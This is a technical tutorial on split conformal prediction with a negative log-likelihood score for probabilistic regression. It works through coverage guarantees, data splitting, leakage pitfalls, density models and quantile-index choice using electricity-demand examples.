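# Split conformal prediction with a negative log-likelihood score for probabilistic regression

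## Density forecasts, prediction sets and coverage

Split conformal prediction surrounds a model's prediction with a set of plausible outcomes. The user chooses in advance how often the set should contain the true outcome, say 90% of the time. The method meets that rate on average for any fitted model, provided that new cases resemble the held-out data in a sense defined below. In probabilistic regression, the model predicts a probability distribution for a numerical outcome instead of a single number. The negative logarithm of the predicted density is then a score that measures how badly an outcome fits the forecast. The user computes this score on the held-out data, uses the results to set a cut-off, and forms the set for each new case from all outcomes whose scores do not exceed the cut-off.

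Suppose a grid operator has a model that forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand from the weather forecast and the day of the week. For tomorrow, the model outputs a normal density with a mean of 30 gigawatts (GW) and a standard deviation of 1 GW. A normal distribution holds 90% of its probability within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean, so the model's 90% interval runs from about 28.4 to 31.6 GW. If demand on such days actually has a mean of 30 GW and a standard deviation of 2 GW, this interval contains the actual demand only about 59% of the time. An error in the mean also lowers coverage. If the true mean is 31 GW and the true standard deviation is 1 GW, the interval contains demand about 74% of the time. A model can also overstate the spread. If it gives a standard deviation of 4 GW when the true one is 2 GW, its 90% interval contains 99.9% of outcomes and is twice as wide as it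 needs to be.

If the outcome is a linear function of the inputs plus independent normal noise of constant variance, the classical regression prediction interval contains the outcome at exactly the stated rate at every input (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026, *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*). This result depends on the linear normal model being true. For a neural network that outputs a density, we usually cannot justify a comparable assumption.

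### Densities and scores

The conditional density f̂(y|x) is the fitted model's density for outcome y given input x. It is never negative and integrates to one over y at every x. The hat distinguishes this estimate from the true density f(y|x), which is unknown. Areas under the density curve are probabilities. In the example, the model's probability that demand falls between 29 and 31 GW is about 68%.

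The log-likelihood of an observed pair is log f̂(y|x), in natural logarithms, and the negative log-likelihood (NLL) score is the same quantity with its sign reversed:

s(x,y) = −log f̂(y|x)

At 30 GW the example density is 0.399 per GW, which gives an NLL of 0.92. At 32 GW the density is 0.054 per GW and the NLL is 2.92.

The NLL is a nonconformity score, a function of input and outcome that is larger when the pair fits the model worse. The usual choice in regression is the absolute residual, the distance between the outcome and a point prediction. *Marginally Useful* (2026) points out that the residual uses only the point prediction from a density forecast. Two forecasters with the same point prediction but different densities therefore produce identical residual-based sets, even though their expected log-likelihoods may differ by any amount. The NLL also depends on the spread and shape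 of the density, but this does not always change the sets. For a normal density with the same standard deviation at every input, the NLL increases with the absolute residual, so the two scores rank outcomes the same way and give the same sets. The rankings differ when the spread varies with the input, or when the density is lopsided or has several peaks.

Given a threshold q̂, the prediction set at x consists of all outcomes y with s(x,y) ≤ q̂. Under the NLL score, these are the outcomes whose predicted density at x is at or above a level set by q̂. They form a highest-density set, which is the smallest set that holds its amount of probability under the model. The set need not be an interval. If a large smelter will either run tomorrow or stand idle, demand may have two likely ranges with an unlikely gap between them, and a highest-density set can leave the gap out. *CD-split and HPD-split*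 (Izbicki, Shimizu and Stern, 2021) gives an example from astronomy, where the density of a galaxy's redshift given its brightness measurements often has several peaks.

The prediction set depends only on the ranking of the scores. The NLL, the negative density −f̂(y|x) and the inverse density 1/f̂(y|x) are increasing functions of one another, so they produce the same prediction sets, and the literature uses all three. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) calls the negative density the "high-density score". Tibshirani and colleagues use the inverse density and prove that, among all methods whose coverage holds for every exchangeable distribution, the one with the smallest sets on average is a conformal predictor that scores by the inverse of the true conditional density. In practice f̂ replaces the true density, and errors in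 f̂ make the sets larger.

Some authors prefer a conformity score, which is large when the fit is good, and take the threshold from the low end of the sorted calibration scores. Izbicki and colleagues use the density itself as this score.

### What coverage means

Coverage is the probability that a prediction set contains the true outcome. The miscoverage level α is the permitted probability of missing it, so α = 0.1 corresponds to a target of 90% coverage. There are several kinds of coverage, which differ in what the probability is averaged over.

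Marginal coverage is an average over calibration sets (the held-out data used to set the threshold) and over new cases. For example, suppose mild days make up four fifths of the year and hot days the rest. If the prediction sets contain the true demand on 98% of mild days and 58% of hot days, their marginal coverage is 90%.

Conditional coverage is the probability that the set contains the outcome at a given input. In the same example, if all hot days are alike, conditional coverage at a forecast temperature of 38 °C is 58%.

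Coverage given the calibration set is the long-run coverage of the threshold computed from that set. One operator's held-out days might give a threshold that covers 87% of later days, and another's might give one that covers 93%, even though the average over possible calibration sets is 90%.

Split conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage, which can be far from conditional coverage, as Lei and Wasserman (2012) show with a simple example in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*. Let x and y be independent standard normal variables. The smallest region of the plane that holds 90% of their joint probability is a disc of radius about 2.15. Slicing the disc at each x gives prediction intervals with marginal coverage of exactly 90%. The interval is ±2.15 at x = 0, where it covers 97% of outcomes, but only ±0.78 at x = 2, where it covers 56%, and it is empty beyond x = 2.15. Because x carries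 no information about y, the sensible interval is ±1.645 at every x. Thresholding the conditional density of y given x, instead of the joint density, gives this interval. Conditional densities do not solve the problem in general, because a single threshold still applies both to inputs where the outcome is easy to predict and to inputs where it is hard.

Marginal coverage is also easy to achieve in a useless way. A procedure that randomly returned the whole number line 90% of the time and the empty set otherwise would have 90% marginal coverage. Recht (2024), quoted in *Marginally Useful*, complained that conformal validity "almost invites you to use garbage prediction functions". This is a fair criticism of the guarantee, but you can usually detect a bad model from the size of its sets. Lei, Robins and Wasserman (2011) illustrate this in *Efficient Nonparametric Conformal Prediction Regions*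 with 20 points drawn from a mixture of two normal distributions. They estimated the density by averaging small bumps placed on each data point, and varied the width of the bumps. Every width gave a region with valid coverage, but bumps that were much too narrow or much too wide gave larger regions.

The data must be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in every order. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this condition, and so do draws without replacement from a finite population. Exchangeable variables can also be dependent. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of two binary variables that take the values (0,1) and (1,0) with probability 3/8 each, and (0,0) and (1,1) with probability 1/8 each. Swapping the variables leaves their joint distribution unchanged, although each one carries information about the other. Electricity demand changes with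 the seasons and the economy, so an operator would need a reason to treat last winter's days and next summer's as exchangeable.

### The procedure in five steps

The threshold is an order statistic. The k-th order statistic of n scores is the k-th smallest score.

1. Split the available data at random into a training set and a calibration set of n points.
2. Fit the density model f̂ to the training set alone, and leave it unchanged from then on.
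3. Score each calibration point by its NLL, −log f̂(y|x), using the outcome that actually occurred.
4. Sort the n scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q̂, where the quantile index k is (1−α)(n+1) rounded up to a whole number. If k exceeds n, set q̂ to infinity.
5. Invert the score: for a new input x, return every outcome y with −log f̂(y|x) ≤ q̂.

The split matters because a flexible model often fits its training data more closely than new data. Scores computed on the training set would then be too small, and so would the threshold. The n held-out calibration cases and the new case are not used to fit the model, so their scores are exchangeable if the cases are, and the coverage guarantee follows from this exchangeability.

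In the earlier example, suppose the operator's model has the right mean but always gives a standard deviation of 1 GW when the true value is 2 GW. With 99 calibration days and α = 0.1, the index k is 90. The 90th smallest score will be near 6.33, which is the NLL of an outcome 3.29 GW from the mean. Tomorrow's prediction set therefore runs from roughly 26.7 to 33.3 GW. It contains the actual demand about 90% of the time, compared with 59% for the model's own interval. The density still has a standard deviation of 1 GW, so any other probability that the operator reads from it, such as the chance of demand above 32 GW, is as wrong as before.

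### Where the method came from

Statisticians have studied distribution-free prediction regions since the 1940s, under the name of tolerance regions. The current line of work on conformal prediction began with *Learning by Transduction* (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, 2013), a conference paper that first appeared in 1998. Gammerman and colleagues wanted a measure of confidence for each prediction in two-class classification. They used the support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends on a subset of the training points, the support vectors. They trained it twice, giving the new example first one label and then the other. If a label makes the new example a support vector, and support vectors are few, the label is suspect, because a typical example would seldom be one. The fraction of examples that are support vectors under the rejected label then measures the doubt about the prediction.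 In their experiments it was typically between 5% and 10%. The new algorithm was less accurate than the standard support vector machine. On 100 test images of handwritten 2s and 7s, it made five errors and left one digit undecided, while the standard machine made one error. Gammerman and colleagues therefore also showed how to attach their confidence measure to the standard machine's predictions.

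Retraining the model for every candidate label is feasible with two classes. A numerical outcome has infinitely many candidates, though, and retraining a large model even once per new case takes a lot of computation. In 2002, Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced the split form, which fits the model once and computes the threshold from a separate set of calibration points. This takes less computation, but the calibration points cannot be used to fit the model.

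Density-based sets came about a decade later. Lei and colleagues considered outcomes without any inputs and ranked them by an estimated density, because the smallest region with a given probability consists of the points where the density exceeds some level. Lei and Wasserman extended the approach to regression, where the set depends on x. For classification, Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, proved that among all rules with a given marginal coverage, the one with the fewest labels on average keeps every label whose true conditional probability exceeds a common threshold. They also noted that the optimal set can be empty, since at some inputs no label may reach the threshold. The same can happen with densities. Their paper is about class probabilities, although it is sometimes credited with the density score as well.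 For the regression version, Angelopoulos and colleagues cite a 2013 paper by Lei and others and a 2020 paper by Izbicki and others.

The logarithmic form is common in work that starts from a likelihood. *Conformal Bayes under Label Shift* (2026) calls the negative log predictive density the natural score for a Bayesian model, whose predictive density averages over the parameter values that remain plausible after training. It cites work combining Bayesian models with conformal prediction going back to 2001. *Conformal Prediction for Generative Models via Adaptive Cluster-Based Density Estimation* (2026) defines the same score for conditional generative models. These models produce random samples of the outcome, so the user must estimate the density from the samples before computing the score.

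## Fitting the density model and computing the score

### Dividing the data

Split conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage for any division of the data into training and calibration sets. A larger training set usually brings the fitted density closer to the true one, which makes the prediction sets smaller, while a larger calibration set makes the threshold more stable. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that a larger calibration set also brings coverage given that set closer to the target. Fisch, Schuster and colleagues (2021), in *Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks*, cite a recommendation of at least a few hundred calibration points.

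*On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction* (Das, Yaghooti and colleagues, 2026) derives the split between training and calibration data that gives the shortest intervals on average when the score is the absolute residual. If the noise is symmetric and the squared error of the fitted function shrinks like m^(−β) with m training points, the excess length of the interval has one part that shrinks like m^(−β) and another that shrinks like 1/n with n calibration points. The best split balances the two parts. For linear regression β is 1, so the training and calibration sets should be of similar size, and in simulations roughly equal halves gave the shortest intervals. The error of flexible models shrinks more slowly, so they need a larger training share. With five inputs and 2,000 data points, the formula put about 91% of the data into training for a kernel smoother, which predicts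 by averaging nearby outcomes, and about 93% for a neural network. Both figures were close to the best shares in the simulations.

These shares depend on the problem, so Das and colleagues also give a way to estimate them without many full-size training runs. The user divides the data into small subsets, tries training shares from 40% to 90% in each, averages the shares that gave the shortest intervals, and extrapolates to the full sample size. For a neural network predicting concrete strength, the best share was 66% in subsets of 206 points, which extrapolated to 88% for the full 824. The search uses outcomes, so it is safest to run it on points that will later go into the training set. The theory covers only residual intervals. A density model must also learn the distribution's spread and shape, so it probably benefits from a somewhat larger training share.

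Results for other models are less consistent. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) changed the split from 50/50 to 75/25 and found no significant change in average coverage. *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested TabPFN and TabICL, two pretrained networks that take the training table as input. A smaller calibration share improved their point predictions but increased the error in coverage. Training-to-calibration ratios of 2:1 or 1:1 were a good compromise for TabPFN, but no ratio was clearly best for TabICL. For a flexible density model, it is reasonable to start by reserving enough calibration points for a stable threshold and training on the rest.

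### What to fix before calibration

The score function s(x,y) must treat the calibration cases and the new case alike. The simplest way to ensure this is to fix everything that enters the score before using any calibration outcome. This includes the model's weights, preprocessing, stopping time, choice of model and random seed. Most violations make the calibration scores, and therefore the threshold, too small.

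Training on the calibration cases is the most obvious violation. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (2026) notes that a score fitted to calibration cases can assign them unusually small values. For example, if the true relationship is linear with normal noise and the user fits 10 coefficients to 100 points, the standard deviation of the residuals on those points is about 95% of the noise standard deviation, because the model fits some of the noise. For errors on new cases, it is about 105%. A 90% threshold computed from the training residuals then covers only about 86% of new outcomes, or about 59% if the user fits 50 coefficients.

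Preprocessing can leak the same information less visibly. One common step replaces a category, such as a postcode, with the average outcome of the cases in that category. If the averages include calibration outcomes, a postcode whose only case is in the calibration set is replaced by that case's outcome, which the model can then predict almost perfectly. Standardising the inputs with means computed from all the data is much less harmful because it uses no outcomes, but it is just as easy to compute the means from the training set.

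Early stopping ends training when the NLL on held-out data stops improving. If the held-out data are the calibration set, the user keeps the weights that happened to fit that set best. Training with several random seeds and keeping the run with the best calibration scores has the same effect. Making these decisions on a validation set taken from the training data avoids the problem.

Liang, Zhu and Barber (2024), in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*, measured how much coverage drops when the calibration set is also used to choose the model. They calibrated each of several fitted models on the same points and kept the one with the narrowest prediction sets, which favours models whose thresholds are low by chance. In a simulation with scaled residuals, a 90% target and 100 calibration points, coverage was 89.0% with two candidate models and 84.1% with 200. With 50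 calibration points and 200 models, it fell to 80.2%. When they used half of the held-out points for selection and the other half for calibration, coverage returned to about 90% or more, but the sets were wider.

The loss is not always this severe. On a protein dataset with 400 candidate models and 500 calibration points, Liang and colleagues found 88.1% coverage without any correction. Their proposed method, which corrects for the selection by including the new case in the selection step instead of splitting the data again, gave 89.9% coverage and slightly narrower sets than the split. *SpeedCP* (2025) tuned two parameters of a conformal method by cross-validation on the calibration set, and found set sizes and conditional coverage similar to those from using separate halves for tuning and calibration. With two parameters and many calibration points, the chosen values are stable, so there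 is much less chance of selecting something that fits the calibration set by luck than in a search over hundreds of neural networks.

Choosing among calibrated models separately for each new case is also unsafe. *Selection-Safe Conformal Early Exit* (2026) studies classifiers that can stop at any of several layers. In one example, the true label is always 1, and each of five layers returns the wrong set {0} on a separate, non-overlapping tenth of the inputs and {0,1} everywhere else. Each layer has 90% coverage, but if the user always takes the smallest set, the combined coverage is 50%. The paper recommends a separate "design" split for choosing layers and transforming scores, so that the final calibration labels are used only to set the threshold.

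Removing outliers from the calibration data can also lower coverage. If the user deletes the 5% of calibration cases with the highest scores, the 90th percentile of the remaining scores is the 85.5th percentile of the original ones, and coverage falls to about 85.5%. Excluding cases based on their inputs is acceptable if the user applies the same rule to new cases. If the user retrains the model on all the data after calibration, the old threshold is no longer valid, because it comes from the earlier model's scores.

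### The normal score

The simplest density model for a neural network is a normal output head. The network has two outputs for each input x: a mean μ̂(x), and the logarithm of a standard deviation σ̂(x). Taking the exponential of the second output ensures that σ̂ is positive. The density is

f̂(y|x) = exp(−(y−μ̂)² / (2σ̂²)) / (σ̂√(2π))

and its negative logarithm is

s(x,y) = log(σ̂√(2π)) + (y−μ̂)² / (2σ̂²)

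The first term depends on the predicted spread, and the second depends on how many standard deviations the outcome lies from the mean. Training usually minimises the average score over the training set.

The following table computes the score for six calibration days of the electricity forecast. Means, standard deviations and outcomes are in GW.

| Day | μ̂ | σ̂ | y | log(σ̂√(2π)) | (y−μ̂)²/(2σ̂²) | NLL |
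|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 1.00 | 30.6 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 27.0 | 0.25 | 27.1 | −0.47 | 0.08 | −0.39 |
| 3 | 28.0 | 0.50 | 28.6 | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 33.0 | 2.00 | 30.6 | 1.61 | 0.72 | 2.33 |
| 5 | 29.0 | 0.50 | 30.0 | 0.23 | 2.00 | 2.23 |
| 6 | 31.0 | 1.00 | 29.2 | 0.92 | 1.62 | 2.54 |

The negative score on day 2 is correct, because a density can exceed one and here it is about 1.5 per GW. On both day 3 and day 4 the outcome is 1.2 standard deviations from the mean, but the scores differ by 1.39, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the two standard deviations. A wide forecast has a low density everywhere, so even an outcome near its centre gets a fairly high score.

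A normal head is only one parametric choice. Eck and Crawford (2019), in *Efficient and minimal length parametric conformal prediction regions*, used the densities of generalized linear models, which extend linear regression to outcomes with other distributions, such as the gamma. They fitted the models by maximum likelihood and used full conformal prediction, which does not split the data. Their regions have valid coverage even when the model is wrong, and their length approaches the shortest possible when it is right.

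### More flexible densities

A mixture density network outputs several normal densities and their weights, so it can represent an outcome with more than one likely range. If component j has weight π_j, mean μ_j and standard deviation σ_j, its contribution on the log scale is

a_j = log π_j − log(σ_j√(2π)) − (y−μ_j)² / (2σ_j²)

The density is the sum of the exponentials of the a_j. To avoid very small numbers, software subtracts the largest a_j, called a* here, before taking exponentials:

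log f̂(y|x) = a* + log Σ_j exp(a_j − a*)

This is the log-sum-exp formula. For the grid with a large smelter, suppose the network gives weight 0.6 to a mean of 30 GW and weight 0.4 to a mean of 33 GW, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 GW. Demand of 30.5 GW then has an NLL of 1.24, while demand of 31.5 GW, midway between the two means, has an NLL of 4.73.

A normalizing flow starts from a simple variable z, usually standard normal, and transforms it into the outcome with an invertible function that depends on x. To score an outcome, the user inverts the function to find z and applies the change-of-variables formula, where φ is the standard normal density:

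log f̂(y|x) = log φ(z) + log |∂z/∂y|

The second term accounts for how much the function stretches or compresses the outcome scale near y. With several outcomes per case, this term becomes the logarithm of the absolute determinant of the matrix of derivatives. The normal head is the special case z = (y−μ̂)/σ̂, whose derivative is 1/σ̂.

Leaving out the derivative gives a different method. In *A Unified Comparative Study with Generalized Conformity Scores for Multi-Output Conformal Regression*, Dheur, Fontana and colleagues (2025) define the score as the distance of z from the origin. They describe the resulting prediction sets as small, but no smaller than those of density-based methods. The sets are transformed balls, which are easy to compute but are not in general highest-density sets.

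Another approach divides the outcome range into bins and trains a classifier to predict which bin contains the outcome. If bin j has predicted probability p_j and width h_j, the density inside it is p_j/h_j and the score is −log p_j + log h_j. The user can omit log h_j only when all bins have the same width, because it is then a constant.

*Conformal Prediction via Regression-as-Classification* (Guha, Natarajan and colleagues, 2024) uses 50 equally spaced points between the smallest and largest training outcomes, and interpolates linearly between their probabilities. Interpolation avoids jumps at the edges of bins, but it makes the area under the curve depend slightly on x, because the two end points contribute only half their probability. The score is therefore not exactly an NLL, although the prediction sets still have valid coverage. An outcome outside the training range has no interpolated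 value, so it is natural to assign it a density of zero. Such outcomes are rare when the training set is large. For example, if 999 training outcomes and a new one are exchangeable, with no ties, the new one has a 0.2% chance of falling outside the training range.

*Conformal Bayes under Label Shift* uses a Bayesian model in which the density, averaged over plausible parameter values, has a closed form. A fixed network maps the input to a feature vector φ(x), and a Bayesian linear regression on those features gives a normal predictive density with variance σ² + φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x). The first term is the noise variance. The second comes from uncertainty about the coefficients, whose covariance matrix is Σ, and grows for inputs unlike the training data. In one experiment with 50 features and only 50 training points, the noise variance was 1 but the predictive variance averaged about 6.4.

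When there is no closed form, the user draws M parameter values and averages the M densities. For an ensemble of separately trained networks, the user averages the networks' densities. In both cases, the user must average the densities, not their logarithms. Suppose two networks predict means of 30 and 32 GW, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 GW. At 30 GW, the average density gives an NLL of 0.92, while the average of the two NLLs is 4.23. At 31 GW, both calculations give 2.23. Averaging the NLLs therefore makes 31 GW look like the best prediction, although it is two standard deviations from both means.

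### Models that only produce samples

For generative models that only produce samples, such as diffusion models, a standard density estimate centers a narrow normal density on each of M samples and averages these densities. The result depends on their width, which the user must choose before calibration.

Wang and colleagues' probabilistic conformal prediction (PCP) avoids the density calculation by scoring an outcome by its distance to the nearest sample. *Conformal Prediction for Generative Models via Adaptive Cluster-Based Density Estimation* relates this score to the NLL by keeping only the largest term in an average of M equally wide normal densities, one centered on each sample. The negative logarithm of that term is a constant plus a fixed positive multiple of the squared distance to the nearest sample, so it ranks outcomes in the same order as the distance does. The prediction set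 is a union of M balls of equal radius. A stray sample in an unlikely region gets a ball as large as any other, which adds unnecessary volume to the set.

The same paper proposes CP4Gen, which first groups the samples into K clusters with K-means. Each cluster becomes one normal component, with its own mean and covariance matrix and a weight equal to its share of the samples. The score again uses only the component with the largest weighted density, so the prediction set is a union of at most K ellipsoids. Replacing the sum by its largest term raises the score by at most log K. This can change the shape of the sets, but their coverage remains valid as long as the user applies the same approximation to the calibration and new cases.

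Clusters with few samples cause a problem because the covariance matrix of a single point is zero, which makes the density infinite. CP4Gen prevents this by adding a small constant to the diagonal of each covariance matrix. The user chooses K on the training data by trying a coarse grid of values and keeping the one that gives the smallest sets. If the true density is a single normal and the model samples from it correctly, the CP4Gen sets become sharper as M grows, while the PCP sets do not.

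The sampling procedure is part of the score. If a user calibrates PCP with 1,000 samples per case but uses only 100 for new cases, the nearest sample is typically farther from the true outcome in the new cases. Their scores are then larger than the calibration scores, and coverage drops. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) proves that the number of samples may vary from case to case if the stopping rule is the same for calibration and new cases and does not use the true outcome. Fixing the number in calibration and varying it afterwards breaks exchangeability. Random sampling preserves exchangeability as long as the user generates the samples in the same way for every case.

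### Which changes affect the prediction sets

Any strictly increasing function of the NLL, such as the negative density, gives the same prediction sets as the NLL itself. *Normalizing Flows for Conformal Regression* (Colombo, 2024) gives the argument. A strictly increasing function b keeps the scores in the same order, so the k-th smallest transformed score is b(q̂), and b(s(x,y)) ≤ b(q̂) holds exactly when s(x,y) ≤ q̂. On day 4 in the table, for example, the threshold is 2.33 on the NLL scale and −0.097 on the negative-density scale, and both versions keep the outcomes with a density of at least 0.097 per GW.

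The argument holds only if b is the same function for every case. If b depends on x, the order of the scores can change, and so can the prediction sets.

A change of units satisfies the condition. One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, so switching from gigawatts to megawatts divides the density by 1,000 and raises every NLL, and therefore the threshold, by log 1000, or about 6.91. Standardising the outcomes with a mean and standard deviation from the training set also adds only a constant. Dividing each region's demand by its own population doesn't satisfy the condition, because the added term differs between regions.

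A nonlinear transformation of the outcome changes the sets even if it is the same for every case. Suppose the model predicts the density g of u = log y. The density of y itself is g(log y|x)/y, so the two scores are related by

−log f̂(y|x) = −log g(log y|x) + log y

The extra term depends on the outcome. For example, suppose log y is standard normal at every x, the model is correct, and the calibration set is very large. Scoring on the log scale gives a 90% set from 0.19 to 5.18 in the original units, with length 4.99. Scoring on the original scale gives a 90% set from 0.04 to 3.61, with length 3.58. The user should score the outcome on the scale where a small set is useful.

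Normalizing constants need similar care. Some models define the density as exp(−E(x,y))/Z(x), where the network computes E and Z(x) makes the density integrate to one. The score is then E(x,y) + log Z(x). Z is often hard to compute, but it varies with x, so dropping it changes the prediction sets. The normal density has this form, with E = (y−μ̂)²/(2σ̂²) and Z = σ̂√(2π). The factor √(2π) is the same for every input, so dropping it doesn't change the sets. Dropping σ̂ as well leaves half the squared scaled residual, ((y−μ̂)/σ̂)²/2, which is a different score. In the table, days 3 and 4 would then have equal scores, and day 5 would have the largest score instead of day 6. The new score is still valid, and it often makes coverage more even across inputs.

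Reusing training code can introduce this problem. A training loss can omit any term that does not depend on the model's parameters, even if the term depends on the outcome. Colombo, for example, drops such a derivative term from the training objective without affecting the fitted parameters. A score, however, can omit only terms that are the same for every input and outcome, so the user should check which terms a loss function leaves out before reusing it as a score.

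### Zero densities, underflow and rounding

If the model gives an outcome a density of zero, the NLL is infinite. This is a valid score, and the user should sort it after all the finite ones. Software that silently removes infinite or missing values is dangerous because it in effect deletes outliers. With 99 calibration points and a 90% target, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, so ten infinite scores make the threshold infinite and every prediction set becomes the whole number line. To avoid zero densities, the user can replace f̂ by (1−ε)f̂ + εg, where g is a broad density fitted to all the training outcomes and ε is small, such as 0.001. The user must fix g and ε before calibration.

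Some densities are computed as zero only because 32-bit arithmetic rounds positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵ to zero. For a normal density with a standard deviation of 1, an outcome 15 standard deviations from the mean has an NLL of about 113, but a program that computes the density and then takes its logarithm returns infinity. Computing the log-density directly, with the normal formula or log-sum-exp, avoids this. This rounding is also a practical reason to prefer −log f̂ to −f̂, since −f̂ can give many different outcomes in the tails the same score of zero.

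A mixture density network can reduce its training loss without limit by centring a component on a single training outcome and shrinking that component's standard deviation σ̂ toward zero. A lower bound on σ̂ built into the model prevents this.

When outcomes are rounded, such as demand recorded to the nearest 0.1 GW, a flexible model can achieve a very low NLL by placing a narrow spike on each recorded value. The prediction sets may then consist of many tiny intervals around the rounded values. A better score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole rounding interval, from 0.05 GW below the recorded value to 0.05 GW above it. Rounding can also produce tied scores, which make coverage somewhat higher than the target.

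An outcome that takes one exact value with positive probability and otherwise varies continuously needs a mixed model. Daily rainfall, for example, is exactly zero on many days. The model gives zero a probability and positive amounts a density, and the two are not directly comparable because changing the units rescales only the density. A density of 0.3 per millimetre, for instance, becomes 3 per centimetre. This can alter the ranking of outcomes and the prediction sets, so the user must choose the units, or a relative weight for the two parts, before calibration.

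## Choosing the quantile index

Once the score function is fixed, the user still has to choose which of the n sorted calibration scores to use as the threshold q̂. If the index is too low, the prediction sets miss the outcome too often, and if it is too high, they are larger than necessary. For a target of 90% coverage, the 90th percentile of the calibration scores is slightly too low, and with few calibration points coverage falls short by several percentage points.

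### The rank argument

Suppose the n calibration scores and the new case's score are exchangeable, and no two are equal. The rank of the new score is its position when all n+1 scores are sorted from smallest to largest. Exchangeability makes every ordering equally likely, so the new score has each rank from 1 to n+1 with probability 1/(n+1).

The user does not know the new score and must take the threshold from the calibration scores alone. If the new score has rank k or lower, at most k−1 calibration scores lie below it, so the k-th smallest calibration score lies above it. If the new score has rank k+1 or higher, at least k calibration scores lie below it, and the k-th smallest is one of them. The new score is therefore at or below q̂ exactly when its rank is at most k. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the general version of this step, which allows ties, the replacement lemma. Adding up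 the probabilities of the first k ranks gives

P(s(x,y) ≤ q̂) = k/(n+1)

for the new pair (x,y). Coverage of at least 1−α requires k ≥ (1−α)(n+1), and the smallest whole number that satisfies this is k = ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉. Rounding up adds less than 1 to k, and so less than 1/(n+1) to the coverage:

1−α ≤ k/(n+1) < 1−α + 1/(n+1)

The argument uses only the order of the scores, so the accuracy of the fitted density plays no part in it.

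The six calibration days scored earlier have sorted scores of −0.39, 0.95, 1.10, 2.23, 2.33 and 2.54. A new score can fall in any of seven gaps, including the regions below the smallest score and above the largest. For 80% coverage, k is 0.8 × 7 = 5.6, rounded up to 6, so the threshold is the sixth score, 2.54, and the marginal coverage is 6/7, or 85.7%. The seven gaps are equally likely only on average over calibration sets. Given these six scores, the probability that a new score exceeds 2.54 may be well above or below 1/7, because the six days may have been unusually easy or hard to predict.

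### Rounding and infinite thresholds

For α = 0.1, the index and the marginal coverage without ties are as follows.

| n | (1−α)(n+1) | k | Marginal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8.1 | 9 | 100% (infinite threshold) |
| 9 | 9.0 | 9 | 90.0% |
| 18 | 17.1 | 18 | 94.7% |
| 20 | 18.9 | 19 | 90.5% |
| 99 | 90.0 | 90 | 90.0% |
| 100 | 90.9 | 91 | 90.1% |
| 1,000 | 900.9 | 901 | 90.01% |

Coverage can only be a multiple of 1/(n+1). *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) describes the available miscoverage levels as a grid, (n+1−k)/(n+1). With 18 calibration points, the steps are 5.3 percentage points wide. The 17th score gives 89.5% coverage, just below a 90% target, so the user has to take the 18th, which gives 94.7%. With one more calibration point, the 18th score gives exactly 90%. When calibration data are scarce, it helps to choose an n that makes (1−α)(n+1) a whole number. For 90% coverage, n could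 be 9, 19 or 29. With hundreds of points, the difference is negligible.

With eight points, k is 9 but there is no ninth score. Even the largest of the eight scores would give a coverage of only 8/9, or 88.9%. The threshold is therefore infinite, and the prediction set is the whole outcome space at every input. Dhillon, Deligiannidis and Rainforth (2024), in *On the Expected Size of Conformal Prediction Sets*, avoid a special case by adding infinity to the calibration scores and taking the k-th smallest of the n+1 values. A finite threshold requires n ≥ (1−α)/α, which means at least 9 points for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. A user with fewer points can collect more or accept a larger α. The guarantee still holds at the larger α because the choice depends on the number of scores, not their values.

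A common mistake is to use ⌈(1−α)n⌉ instead of ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉. With 20 calibration points and α = 0.1, the wrong index selects the 18th smallest score, which gives marginal coverage of 18/21, or 85.7%. The correct index selects the 19th, which gives 19/21, or 90.5%. The error shrinks as n grows, with the wrong index giving 89.1% at n = 100 and 89.9% at n = 1,000.

The extra point accounts for a possible miss on the new case. If the threshold is the 18th of 20 scores, two calibration scores exceed it, a miss rate of exactly 10%. A miss on the new case would make three in 21, or 14.3%. With the 19th score as the threshold, one calibration score exceeds it, and a miss on the new case would make two in 21, or 9.5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues express the same correction as a stricter limit on the calibration miss rate, α − (1−α)/n instead of α. At n = 20 the limit is 5.5%, which allows only one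 score above the threshold.

### Reading the threshold in software

The safest way to compute the threshold is to sort the scores in ascending order and take the k-th. In languages with zero-based indexing, such as Python, this is the entry at index k−1. If k exceeds n, the program should return infinity.

Many programs instead call a quantile function, which converts a level between 0 and 1 to a position in the sorted list. The documentation for Python's NumPy library lists 13 conventions for this conversion. The following table shows what three of them return with 20 scores and α = 0.1, when the correct threshold is the 19th score.

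| NumPy method | At level 1−α = 0.9 | At level k/n = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| "linear" (default) | between the 18th and 19th | between the 19th and 20th |
| "higher" | 19th | 20th |
| "inverted_cdf" | 18th | 19th |

The default method sorts the n scores and interpolates between the two on either side of position (n−1) × level, counting from zero. With 20 scores and a level of 0.9, the position is 17.1, a tenth of the way from the 18th score to the 19th. By the rank argument, coverage is guaranteed only to be at least that of the 18th score, 85.7%. If the scores were uniformly distributed, coverage would be 86.2%.

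At level k/n, the default returns a value slightly above the k-th score whenever k is less than n. This threshold is valid but a little conservative. If the model gives an outcome a density of zero, its score is infinite. When the (k+1)-th score is infinite, the interpolated threshold is infinite too, even if the k-th score is finite.

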